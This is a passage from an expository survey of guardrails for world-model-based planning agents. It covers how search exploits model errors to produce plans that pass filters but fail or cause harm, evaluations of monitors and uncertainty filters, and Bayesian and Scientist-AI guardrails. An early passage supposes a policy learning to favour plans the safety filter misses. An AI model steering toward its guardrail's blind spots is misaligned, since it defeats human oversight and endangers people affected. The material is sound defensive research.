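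In practice the misses are probably not independent, because one gap in the training data affects many similar plans. This correlation can lower the failure rate. If the guardrail missed every hazard in 1% of situations and none in the others, its average miss rate would still be 1%, but the planner would choose a hazardous plan only 1% of the time. An average miss rate of 1% is therefore compatible with a failure rate anywhere between 1% and 100%, so it gives no useful upper bound. Conformal calibration doesn't give one either, because its guarantee covers a new hazard drawn in the same way as the calibration examples, whereas the planner picks hazards for their high scores from those the guardrail has let through.

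A planner benefits from using the guardrail's errors only when hazardous plans do the task better than safe ones, so the danger grows with the conflict between the task and safety.

The filter's advantage also depends on how the agent reacts to a refusal. If the planner responds to each refusal by proposing its next-best hazardous plan, the chance that at least one gets through reaches 63% after 100 attempts. A policy trained to avoid refusals could also come to favor plans that the filter misses.

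*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between hazards that the cost omits and hazards that it covers but underestimates. The guardrail in this example makes the second mistake. The survey interprets earlier experiments as showing that satisfying an internal cost condition does not prove that the model predicted the real cost correctly.

### Longer searches that produced worse plans

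Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this kind of selection spoils a plan in practice. The title refers to a known weakness of image classifiers. A computer can adjust a mosaic of coloured blocks until a classifier is 99% confident that it shows a tabby cat, even though it looks nothing like one. They call a plan adversarial if the world model predicts that it will reach the goal but the plan fails when carried out.

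They used published world models, among them DINO-WM and LeWM, which encode images as latent states. Most of the tests used a planner called the cross-entropy method. It begins with a broad probability distribution over sequences of actions and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw 300 sequences from the distribution.
2. Use the world model to predict where each one ends.
3. Keep the 30 whose predicted endings are closest to the goal image.
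4. Fit the distribution to those 30.

The planner normally stops after 30 iterations and returns the mean of the final distribution. Tian and his co-authors instead took the plan after every iteration, ran it in a simulator from the same starting state, and recorded whether it reached the goal.

In the Wall task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, success declined only from 0.68 to 0.64, and on TwoRoom, another navigation task, from 0.80 to 0.77.

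They then counted the problems that a planner solved at some iteration but failed with its final plan, across thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. These seven covered three world models and two planners, so the failure isn't limited to one design. The other six lost at most 8%, and two lost none. With the same planner, DINO-WM lost 64 of 122 solved problems on Wall and none of 50 on PointMaze, another navigation task.

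Tian and colleagues measured this selection on Wall by executing 50 candidates from a single iteration and comparing their predicted and actual costs. At iteration 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates reflected a difference in actual cost. At iteration 20, only 44% did, and the rest was model error. As the search narrowed, the model's errors came to vary more across candidates than the actual costs did.

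The table gives scores for several monitors that might recognise such plans. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the monitor separates failing plans from successful ones perfectly.

| What the monitor measures | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted ending from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
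| Largest single action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The novelty scores fail because the predicted endings are not novel. For all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall, and for 95% of those on Cube, the predicted ending was as close to the training data as a real image is. This is also a reason not to rely on human inspection. A person would notice a car that jumps out of a forbidden rectangle, but these predicted endings are ordinary pictures of the agent at its goal.

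The researchers traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. The model learned both, and its error on validation data looked normal. But it predicted only half the change in position that an action causes, so the planner came to favour actions that were too large. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82, and the share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell from 52% to 5%.

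Limiting the planner to actions of a normal size was less effective. It reduced the losses on Wall to 37% and left them at 16% on Cube, where only 3% of the actions had been out of range. The planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

These plans missed their goals but did not harm anyone or break a safety rule, and the experiments included no guardrail. They show that a standard planner can turn a working plan into a failing one that scores better under the model. If the designer added a guardrail cost to the total, the same search would act on it too, but these results don't show how often the search would get a hazard past the guardrail. Replanning also helps a great deal with missed goals. When the agent could make a second plan, and each search stopped after 10 iterations, success on Wall was 0.88. Replanning would help less if the first plan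 had already caused irreversible harm.

### A safety constraint inside the search

The closest test of a guardrail gives a more reassuring result. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) simulated a small robot that drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. A network predicted the robot's distance to the nearest hazard from the latent state. The planner had to keep this predicted distance above a safety margin at every step of the plan, and the amount above the margin could shrink by at most 5% per step. An episode ended at the first violation.

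Younger's own planner starts from a sampled plan and improves it by solving a series of simplified optimisation problems. In the main comparison, it violated the constraint in 21% of episodes. Two standard planners, each drawing about 65,000 sequences in each of six rounds, did so in 25%. For each planner, between 93% and 98% of violations came after it carried out a plan that the learned constraint had rejected. The planners carried out rejected plans when they had found no acceptable one, because they had no backup policy. A violation followed within the planning horizon on 0.04% of steps after an accepted plan, compared with 3% after a rejected plan.

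So a search over nearly 400,000 sequences per step seldom found a hazardous plan that the constraint accepted, which is much better than the worst case in the arithmetic above. This may be partly because the robot's sensors measure its distance to the hazards directly, which gave the network an easy quantity to predict. The actions also had only two dimensions, forward force and turning. A guardrail for an agent that writes to customers would have neither advantage.

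The figures for accepted and rejected plans come from runs with a margin of at least 10 cm, and the violation rate also depended on the margin. A wider margin protects against small errors in predicted distance, but only while the robot has somewhere safe to go. On the easier of the two tasks, Younger's planner violated the constraint in 57% of episodes with no margin and in 7% with a margin of 50 cm, though the robot also received much less reward at 50 cm. On the harder task, violations fell from 37% to 13% at 10 and 20 cm, then rose to 43% at 50 cm, where the planner more often found no acceptable plan nearby.

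### Reading the actions back from the predictions

Tian and his co-authors also propose a repair they call the round-trip check. Suppose a plan calls for a robot to move 10 cm, but the predicted states show it moving 4 cm. A second, small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the action that led from one to the other. It returns 4 cm, and the planner penalizes the plan for the mismatch with the planned 10 cm.

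The world models in these tests predict one latent state for every five actions. Many sets of five lead to the same state, so the network can recover only the sum of the actions. Comparing sums raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.76. Comparing single actions reached 0.64, and penalizing disagreement among several models reached 0.61. The check added at most 3.1% to the planning time and required no change to the world model.

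The check works without identifying which plans are adversarial. An adversarial plan only has to be less consistent with its own prediction than the best good plan, by enough to cancel the model's mistaken preference for the adversarial one. The check helped in all seven combinations where the planner lost many solved problems, and the gain was statistically significant in five of them. In the other combinations it brought no significant gain, and success sometimes fell, from 1.00 to 0.92 on PointMaze and from 0.67 to 0.52 on PushT, a block-pushing task, with a third world model.

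This check can't detect some of the errors that a guardrail would need protection from, because the small network learns from the same recordings as the world model. In the earlier example of a car on a wet road, a network trained on the same dry-road data would infer "full braking" from the predicted states. That matches the plan, so the check would find no error and the car would crash.

### Training on the planner's mistakes

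Another approach is to retrain the world model so that it makes fewer errors on the actions the planner tries. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this with DINO-WM in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. Their planner starts with random actions and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most reduces the predicted distance to the goal.

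Online world modelling is meant to correct distribution shift by training the model on what happens when a simulator carries out the planner's plans. It raised success from 68% to 88% on PointMaze, but success stayed at 76% on PushT and 80% on Wall. The researchers conclude that missing data is not necessarily the cause of the gap between the model's predictions and the simulator's results.

Adversarial world modelling needs no simulator. For each recorded step, a program finds a small change to the latent state and the action that increases the model's prediction error. The model then learns to predict the recorded next state despite that change. Success rose to 92% on PushT, 96% on Wall and 98% on PointMaze. The improvement seems to come from smoothing the objective that the planner minimises. Before this training, the objective had many small dips where the planner got stuck, and afterwards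 it had one broad basin around a good plan.

Smoothing could have a drawback for guardrails that these experiments didn't measure. The training treats a slightly changed action as having the same result, which is reasonable in the middle of a table but false at its edge. A model trained this way could underestimate how suddenly a safe action becomes hazardous. Agrawal and colleagues find that planning gets worse if the changes are too large.

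They also report that the cross-entropy method produced almost no gap between model and simulator, but they measured this in PointMaze, where Tian et al. also found no losses. A planner that looks robust on one task may not be robust on another, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the failures on Wall.

### Using the model to judge proposals

A planner can also rely less on its world model. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separates finding plans from comparing them, two jobs that a planner usually gives to the same model. A model that is too optimistic by the same amount about every plan will still rank them correctly. Improving a plan step by step demands more of the model, because the planner relies on how the predicted cost changes as the actions change. The predicted cost equals the true cost minus the model's optimism, so the planner can lower it either by improving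 the plan or by choosing actions that the model is more optimistic about.

Their main experiments used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. From 720 saved states, they measured how far the robot ended from its current subgoal as the number of gradient search steps increased. The actual error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and was 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, so the amount by which the model underestimated the error almost doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

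At 300 saved states, they then executed eight plans from each of three sources and compared the results with the model's ranking. Picking at random would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the plans | Rank correlation with the actual results | Model picked the best plan | Average optimism | Actual error of the model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 17.4 | 24.3 |
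| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27% | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| Learned proposals for the current goal | 0.28 | 22% | 1.2 | 23.0 |

With the same weights, the model usefully ranked the recorded and proposed plans but not the plans from its own search. Part of the reason may be that eight plans from one search method are similar in quality, so there is less to rank. That wouldn't explain why the model's optimism was about nine times as high for these plans as for the recorded ones, and more than 14 times as high as for the learned proposals.

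CriticJEPA therefore trains a separate network on recorded trajectories to propose plans, and uses the world model only to choose among them. On the standard maze tasks, carrying out a single proposal succeeded in 44.7% of episodes, and ordinary gradient search succeeded in 67.6%. Choosing from a pool of proposals raised success to 78.7%. Adjusting each proposal in five small steps that kept it close to the original raised success to 89.1%, with about a twenty-sixth of the computation of the full search. In a test on one model, success was 94.7% with two such steps and 90.7% with twenty, so here too the benefit of search came in the first few steps.

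With such a design, a guardrail would have fewer plans to judge, and those plans would be similar to the ones in its training data. If 10 of the 100 proposals in a pool are hazardous, a guardrail that independently misses 1% of hazards lets at least one through about 10% of the time. The chance is one in a thousand for a single proposal and nearly 100% for the million-plan search. However, Liu and colleagues tested neither safety costs nor hazards, and the design is only as safe as the behaviour it learns from. It also excludes plans unlike anything in the recordings, and finding such plans is much of the reason for building an agent that searches.

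In *Skill-JEPA*, Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) leave the planner as it is but let it search over "skills", short sequences of actions learned from recordings, so that its first candidates resemble the training data. Average success on goals 80 steps away rose from 42% to 62%. They also prove a limit on the model's average error for those first candidates. The limit no longer applies directly once the planner starts to concentrate on the candidates with the best predicted outcomes, which is when it begins to exploit the model's errors.

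### More search and better models

More computation does not reliably help a planner whose model has errors it can exploit. On Wall, tripling the candidates changed success from 0.39 to 0.45, not a significant gain, and doubling the iterations lowered it to 0.28. In the maze experiments, success was 70% with five times as many starting candidates at the planner's lowest level, compared with 72% before.

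A similar limit appears when language models write programs and tests are used to select a correct one. Some wrong programs pass the tests, so each further attempt adds another chance of accepting one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) calculates that the best number of attempts can be three or fewer even if computation is free. If accepting a wrong program does ten times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the best number is zero for almost all the models it studied. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirms part of the underlying pattern on newer sets of problems, where a model's accuracy on a single attempt is also correlated with how often its wrong programs pass.

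Looking further ahead is different from comparing more plans. In Younger's experiments, violations became rarer when the planner looked 20 or 30 steps ahead instead of 10, presumably because it had more time to steer away. But each horizon had its own world model, so differences between the models may explain some of the improvement.

Better models reduce the problem, but a planner can cancel the improvement by searching more plans. If the errors in the first example were half as large, the best of a million plans would look too good by 2.4 of the old standard deviations, about the same as the 2.5 for the best of 100 plans under the old model. Likewise, a guardrail that misses 0.1% of hazards instead of 1% lets 100 hazardous plans through instead of 1,000, and the planner still picks one of them.

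*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes the relation exact for problems with a finite number of states and actions. It calls a model exploitable if there are two policies that the model ranks one way and reality the other. It proves that, apart from trivial cases, every model that doesn't rank all policies correctly has such a pair, even among policies that are nearly the best possible. This alone is no cause for alarm, since the two policies may differ by a negligible amount. The more useful result concerns disagreements larger than some tolerance ε. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, there are none as long as the planning horizon is at most

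H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

where δ is the model's largest error in the probabilities of the next state. For ε = 1 and δ = 1%, H is ½ × (2 + 20) = 11 steps. To plan 101 steps ahead with the same tolerance, δ must fall to 0.01%. The model has to become a hundred times more accurate for the planner to look about nine times as far.

The δ in this formula is the error for the worst state and action, which an average over held-out recordings can't reveal. On TwoRoom, recomputing some of the model's internal statistics reduced its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, yet the share of solved problems that the planner lost went from 7% to 10%. That increase is small and may be chance, but cutting the average loss by 80% clearly did not fix the planner. Correcting the positions on Wall did fix it there, because this removed the specific error the planner was using.

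### Repairs that need a simulator or cheap trials

Finding out whether a planner exploits its model takes many trials. Tian and his co-authors suggest running their test on about 50 problems first. With 30 iterations per problem, that comes to 1,500 executions, each from an exact copy of the starting state. They also chose the weight of the round-trip penalty by trying four values on about 50 separate problems. Online world modelling needs a simulator throughout training.

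Adversarial training, learned proposals and learned skills need only recordings, so they are easier to use where there is no simulator. Liu and colleagues chose their settings on a single maze model and used them unchanged on other models and tasks. But the evidence that any of these repairs works comes almost entirely from simulators, where a failed plan does no damage and researchers can reset the environment.

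A chemical plant usually has a simulator based on known physics and chemistry, so engineers could run the same tests there, at least for hazards that the simulator reproduces. An agent that writes to a company's customers has no such simulator. Its developers can't test thirty versions of a message on the same customer, because the customer would remember the earlier ones. They could train a model to simulate the customer, but that model would have its own errors for the planner to find.

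## Uncertainty estimates that stay low when the model is wrong

When no simulator can show which plans exploit the world model's errors, designers usually estimate how reliable each prediction is and treat unreliable ones as unsafe. The simulated car in the earlier example would then stay out of the forbidden rectangle even though nobody had labelled that area dangerous. This works only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the model is wrong. One robot filter of this kind greatly reduced failures in its tests, but a later study of the same type of world model found that the estimated uncertainty can fall while the error grows.

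### How UNISafe measures disagreement

UNISafe, the filter by Seo and colleagues, uses a world model from the Dreamer family, which learns from camera images. It adds an ensemble of small networks that each predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. The ensemble has ten networks for a simulated car and five for a robot arm. The networks in each ensemble learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights. Training makes their predictions converge for transitions similar to many in the recordings, but the predictions usually spread out for transitions unlike any recorded. This spread is called the ensemble disagreement.

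A simple measure of spread would also respond to randomness in the world. Each network therefore predicts a bell curve, with a mean and a variance, and the disagreement score is

u = H(average of the curves) − average of H(each curve)

where H is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If every network predicts the same wide curve, the two terms cancel and the score is zero.

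Suppose two networks predict where a block will come to rest, their means are a distance d apart, and both curves have standard deviation σ. The formula then becomes

u = ln 2 − ln(1 + exp(−d²/4σ²))

When two networks predict mean positions 2 cm apart, the score is 0.38 if each predicts a standard deviation of 1 cm and 0.005 if each predicts 10 cm. If both predict the same wrong position with the same standard deviation, the score is zero.

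UNISafe uses the score as follows:

1. Held-out recordings set a threshold ε for the disagreement.
2. The margin function becomes min{l(z), κ(ε − u)}, where κ is a positive constant. It is negative if the model predicts a known failure or if the disagreement is above ε.
3. Reinforcement learning computes the safety value and the backup policy from this new margin, so the backup policy learns to avoid unfamiliar transitions as well as known failures.
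4. During operation, the filter overrides an action if its disagreement is above ε or if the safety value of the predicted next state is too low. If even the backup action has a disagreement above ε, the robot can halt and wait for a person.

In the mathematical description, the safety value depends on both the latent state and the uncertainty. In the version Seo and colleagues built for the arm, the value network receives only the latent state, and the uncertainty affects the network through the margin.

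### What the threshold guarantees

The conformal calibration described earlier used held-out hazards to limit how many hazards a filter misses. Seo and colleagues have no examples of the transitions missing from their recordings, so they calibrate on familiar recordings, which limits false alarms rather than missed hazards.

For a robot playing Jenga, the disagreement threshold was set using 30 held-out recordings. The threshold is the 28th smallest of 30 values, one per recording, each the 90th percentile of the disagreement scores across that recording's steps. For a new recording of the same kind, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its steps score at or below the threshold.

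The guarantee means that the filter rarely flags familiar transitions, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar ones the filter misses. A score that gave every transition the same number would satisfy the guarantee and never raise an alarm. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a world model can be biased even where it has data, so it may also mispredict transitions that score below the threshold.

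The choice of threshold can greatly affect how many unsafe states a filter recognises. In one car simulation, the training data were 1,000 safe recordings that never showed the forbidden region. The filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% with a threshold 0.3 higher. The higher threshold would still have satisfied the guarantee, because it produces fewer false alarms.

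### Tests with a car, blocks and a Jenga tower

In the same simulation, a novelty detector that used only latent states recognised 56% of unsafe states, while one that used both states and actions recognised 87%. The score has to take the action into account because the world model can predict a familiar-looking result for an unfamiliar manoeuvre, as with the adversarial plans described earlier.

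A second simulation put an obstacle in the middle, and its training data contained 1,000 careful recordings and 50 random ones, some of which showed failures. From 181 difficult starting states, UNISafe kept the car safe 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the original latent safety filter. Over about 10,000 recoverable starting states, the two did about equally well, at 97% and 98%. With 500 random recordings, the filters also classified states equally well. UNISafe therefore helps most when failures are rare in the training data, which is likely to be true of most serious harms that a general agent could cause.

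In the next simulation, an arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, disagreement not separated from randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

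UNISafe halved the failure rate to 20%, which is still high, and overrode more than a third of all actions. The variant in the last row had slightly fewer failures but left over a quarter of the runs unfinished. When UNISafe filtered a different controller, which imitated successful demonstrations, it cut failures from 44% to 15% but also left 28% of the runs unfinished.

The most impressive result came from a real Franka arm that had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training set had 720 recordings, including 90 failures. The researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had collapsed the tower and let each filter intervene. The tower fell in 8% of the runs with UNISafe and 82% with the original filter, even though the original filter had a stricter threshold to make the comparison fair. Fifty runs are enough to show a difference this large. The 95% confidence interval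 for UNISafe's failure rate is about 2% to 19%.

The blocks were always arranged in nearly the same way, and the replayed actions did not adapt to the filter. Seo and colleagues report that the filter can't work reliably with a very different tower, but it can detect the difference and halt. They did not test it against a planner that searches for actions with low disagreement, which would be a closer comparison with a guardrail cost.

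### Imagined futures that drift back to familiar states

Disagreement measures the reliability of one prediction, but a planner chains many predictions. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement still reflects the total error after a long chain. They studied the recurrent state-space model, the architecture that Dreamer and UNISafe use. They trained it five times on each of four simulated control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move), each time with an ensemble of five predictors.

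To measure the true error, they added a decoder that reads body positions from the latent state. They had the model predict 50 steps, ran the same actions in the simulator from the same starting point, and compared the positions. In each training run, they did this for the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest.

The error grew along the imagined paths from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. The disagreement stayed low on paths from familiar states, while on paths from unfamiliar states it began high and soon fell to the same low level. When the model received a new camera image at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar states and improved from unfamiliar ones.

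Disagreement may have fallen partly because of how the researchers chose the starting states. They picked the ten with the highest scores, which are likely to be followed by lower ones whatever the model does. But they also picked the familiar states for their low scores, so selection alone should have made those scores rise. Instead, the scores stayed low while the error grew.

Berger and colleagues explain the pattern by an attractor, a region that the imagined paths drift towards. In two-dimensional plots of the latent states, paths that began in unfamiliar states bent back towards states that were common in training. The ensemble members all have plenty of data on those common states, so they agree on what usually follows, even though the real robot is in a different state.

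By contrast, a model that works on physical variables, such as joint angles and velocities, made unstable predictions from an unfamiliar state, and its uncertainty rose with its error. Small mistakes in these variables tend to produce combinations of angles and speeds unlike anything in the data, so the ensemble members are less likely to agree. *Biased Dreams* compares the two kinds of model directly in only one plot, for a similar cheetah robot, but earlier studies of models that use physical variables support the result.

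Berger and colleagues caution that the plots are only qualitative evidence, and describe the drift as an observation, not a definitive finding. The comparison of error and disagreement is stronger evidence because it rests on 500 imagined paths for each setting. They suspect that the cause lies in how these models learn their latent states. If so, a better uncertainty score would not be enough to fix the problem. They did not test the type of model LeCun favours.

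The drift also made the model overestimate rewards. In 5,000 imagined paths per setting from random starting states, it systematically predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions. The model was trained mostly on data from a controller that was improving at its task, so the familiar states appear to have been those with high rewards. Drift could also make a model overestimate safety. In the Jenga data, seven in eight recordings showed no failure, so a path that drifts towards familiar states probably drifts towards states in which the tower is standing. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments in *Biased Dreams* included no safety filter.

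UNISafe has some protection against this. It checks a proposed action by looking one step ahead from the latest observation, where disagreement is most informative. Its safety value also depends on the worst moment of an imagined future, so high disagreement at step 3 still counts even if it has fallen by step 10. In a planner that averaged uncertainty over the whole plan, low values at later steps would offset the high early value.

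Neither feature helps when the path starts in a familiar state and the disagreement stays low. A safety value learned from such paths can be wrong even if no step crossed the threshold. Frequent new observations limit the damage, unless the harm becomes unavoidable before they reveal the error.

### Evidence that errors are predictable

Hansen and Wang (2026) are much more optimistic in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They argue that world models go wrong mainly where they lack data, and that signals inside the model can reveal those places. In one example, a model meets a new maze and reconstructs it with the walls of a maze from its training data. In another, the ball in the video game Pong jumps back into play after a point.

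They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and tested three signals:

- They turn the predicted latent state into an image, encode the image again, and measure how much the latent state has changed.
- The model produces each prediction in several refinement steps, and they measure how much the prediction still moves in the later ones.
- They repeat the prediction with different random numbers and measure how much the results vary.

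Each signal is divided by the scene's usual amount of motion, because fast scenes raise all three. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude with prediction quality. This is strong evidence that a model's errors produce signals that a monitor can measure without labels.

The evidence is weaker for the most dangerous kind of error, in which the imagined scene departs from the real one. The three signals scored between 0.92 and 0.94 at detecting this error, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the amount of motion in the scene alone scored 0.93. The signals were clearly better than motion at detecting when the model ignored the agent's actions, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 compared with 0.80. The researchers aggregated all these scores by task, so they mainly show which tasks the model handles badly, while a guardrail has to detect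 which action within a task the model is mispredicting.

These findings are compatible with those of Berger and colleagues, because a signal can separate easy sequences from hard ones and still fail to rise as the error builds up along a single path. The models and uncertainty scores also differ. Planning results also support disagreement scores, since penalizing disagreement raised success on the Wall task in the tests described earlier.

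Hansen and Wang also use their signals to collect better data. Their program imagines several sequences of actions, picks the one on which the model seems least reliable, and carries it out in the simulator. On ten new tasks, the model's average planning score was 0.28 before further training. It rose to 0.33 after training on 50 recordings per task collected this way, and to 0.36 with the same number of recordings from experts or from people playing freely. Training on recordings of random actions lowered it to 0.23. These scores come from three episodes per task.

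Curiosity again conflicts with safety here, because the procedure seeks out the actions that UNISafe would refuse. For an agent that deals with real customers or runs a real chemical plant, the missing data may be recordings of accidents, which it can't safely collect this way. Hansen and Wang leave open whether their results hold for larger models or real robots.

*MEND* (2026) proposes correcting such errors while the model runs, without retraining it. The method detects a doubtful prediction, then locates and repairs the wrong parts of the latent state. This looks feasible because a small part of the latent state accounts for a disproportionate share of the error, but the paper reports limits to what the repair can recover.

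### The most pessimistic plausible hypothesis

For general agents, the closest counterpart to ensemble disagreement is a proposal to judge each action by the most pessimistic hypothesis that still fits the data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee of experts in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could overrule that member, but if the agent uses the highest prediction of harm from any member, the true risk can't be higher than that prediction.

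Suppose the car with weaker brakes is travelling at 20 m/s, and its hypotheses about its deceleration under full braking range from 7 to 9 m/s². The most pessimistic one gives a stopping distance of 400/14 = 28.6 m, which is less than 4 m longer than the original estimate. The car needs 50 m on the wet road, so it still brakes too late because the correct hypothesis isn't on the list. If the list includes a deceleration of 4 m/s², the car brakes in time, but it also starts braking 25 m too early on every dry day for as long as that hypothesis remains plausible.

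The method therefore needs a rule for which hypotheses are plausible. Bengio and colleagues use Bayesian inference, which gives each hypothesis a posterior probability proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it assigned to the data. They rank the hypotheses by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. The action's estimated risk is the highest risk predicted by any hypothesis they keep.

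Suppose three theories are left:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The average risk, weighted by probability, is 0.87%, so an agent with a 1% limit would act. With α = 0.05, the rule keeps A and B and the estimated risk is 2%, so the agent refuses. With α = 0.005, the rule also keeps C, and the estimate rises to 60%.

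Bengio and colleagues prove that this estimate is at least as high as the true risk at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

The proof relies on the fact that data generated by the true theory seldom lower that theory's probability far below its starting value. The chance that its posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. Unlike conformal calibration, the result doesn't require new situations to resemble old ones, so it applies to an agent whose own actions change what it observes.

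The guarantee requires the true theory to have a prior above zero, and choosing α requires knowing roughly how large that prior is. If the prior is 1% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005. If the prior is one in a million, α must be below 5 in 100 million, and a theory with a posterior probability of one in ten million can then veto an action. A theory detailed enough to describe an open-ended environment correctly would be one of a vast number, so its prior would probably be tiny. If the true theory isn't among those considered, the guarantee fails for every value of α.

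An ensemble of five networks gives just five predictions, so using the most pessimistic one helps only if at least one network predicts the harm.

### What the caution costs

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards. If a single reward exceeds a limit, the game "explodes" and ends, so seeking high rewards conflicts with safety. The rewards depend on ten hidden binary digits, which gives 1,024 theories with equal priors, and the true one is always among them. They ran 10,000 games of at most 25 steps each.

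With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Values in between gave results similar to averaging the theories' predictions, sometimes better and sometimes worse. For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is so low that the guardrail left the agent with little it could do. This happened even though a game with 1,024 known possibilities is about as favourable a test as one could design.

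Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk of a long series of actions. One guardrail in the test had access to the true theory and allowed actions with up to a 10% risk of an explosion. An agent that took 25 actions at that limit would have a 93% chance of an explosion.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. They suggest that a mentor's demonstrations of harmless behaviour might rule out theories that predict harm everywhere. Another open problem is that a trained network would have to approximate the posterior probabilities, and the agent proposing actions might learn to find loopholes in that network. The proof assumes exact probabilities, so it does not cover the model exploitation described in the previous section.

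### Scientist AI and the limits of the evidence

Bengio and others have since proposed a broader design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its core is a predictor that has no goals of its own and estimates the probability of statements in natural language. A separate program uses these estimates as a guardrail, withholding any output that would raise the predicted risk of harm too far above the risk of giving no answer.

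*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) considers a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way, as if it were pursuing a hidden goal. It proves that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor under certain assumptions, including that training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The guarantee is relative to the Bayesian posterior, the best conclusion from the available data and the prior. It does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

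The failures in this section are mistakes of that kind, which a predictor can make without a hidden goal. One trained only on dry roads, for example, could wrongly report a stopping distance of 25 m. If the Scientist AI argument succeeds, it removes one reason to distrust a guardrail's predictions, but it does not show that the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests giving such a guardrail a range of probabilities instead of a single number, so that it could act, abstain, or defer the decision. A natural rule would be to act if the whole range is below the limit, abstain if the whole range is above it, and ask a person if the limit falls in between. With a limit of 1%, the agent in the three-theory example would have a range from 0.1% to 60% and would ask. This is a sensible response to real ambiguity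 if it doesn't happen too often. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day and defers 5% of them asks 50 questions a day. The agent also asks only if at least one of its theories predicts a risk above the limit.

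## Models that no longer match the world

A world model becomes stale when the world changes after training and the model no longer matches it. A model that predicted well in its developers' tests can therefore predict badly a year later. The ensemble disagreement from the previous section may give no warning of this, but an agent can compare its predictions with what it then observes. In the earlier braking example, this comparison would have come too late to prevent the crash.

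### How a correct model becomes wrong

The simplest cause is a change in the world. Brakes wear down, or a software company changes how its program responds to a command, but the model still predicts the old result.

Late observations have a similar effect even if the model is still accurate. Suppose a robot's camera images arrive 0.4 seconds late and a cup is moving along a conveyor at 0.5 m/s. The model correctly predicts the cup's motion from its position in the image, but the cup is already 20 cm further along. An agent that runs a warehouse from last night's stock figures has the same problem, with a delay of hours.

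The agent's own behaviour can also change how others react. Suppose an agent has learned that customers pay within a week of a reminder. If it sends reminders every month, customers may learn that a second one always follows and start to ignore the first. The same action in a state that looks the same then has a different result.

### Predictions that change their own targets

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In their notation, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people act on the predictions of model θ. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

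PR(θ) = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

Ordinary training minimises the loss on data that already exist, which came from an earlier model or from none.

Their simplest example is a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to loans. Suppose 70% of a group of applicants would default if the bank's prediction had no influence. When the bank predicts a default rate of p, the interest it charges changes the actual rate to

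70% + 0.25 × (p − 50%)

The bank's first model, trained on old data, predicts that 70% of the applicants will default, but 75% do. After retraining on those loans, the model predicts 75%, and 76.3% default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 76.7%. Perdomo and his co-authors call this final model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data that results from its use would not change it.

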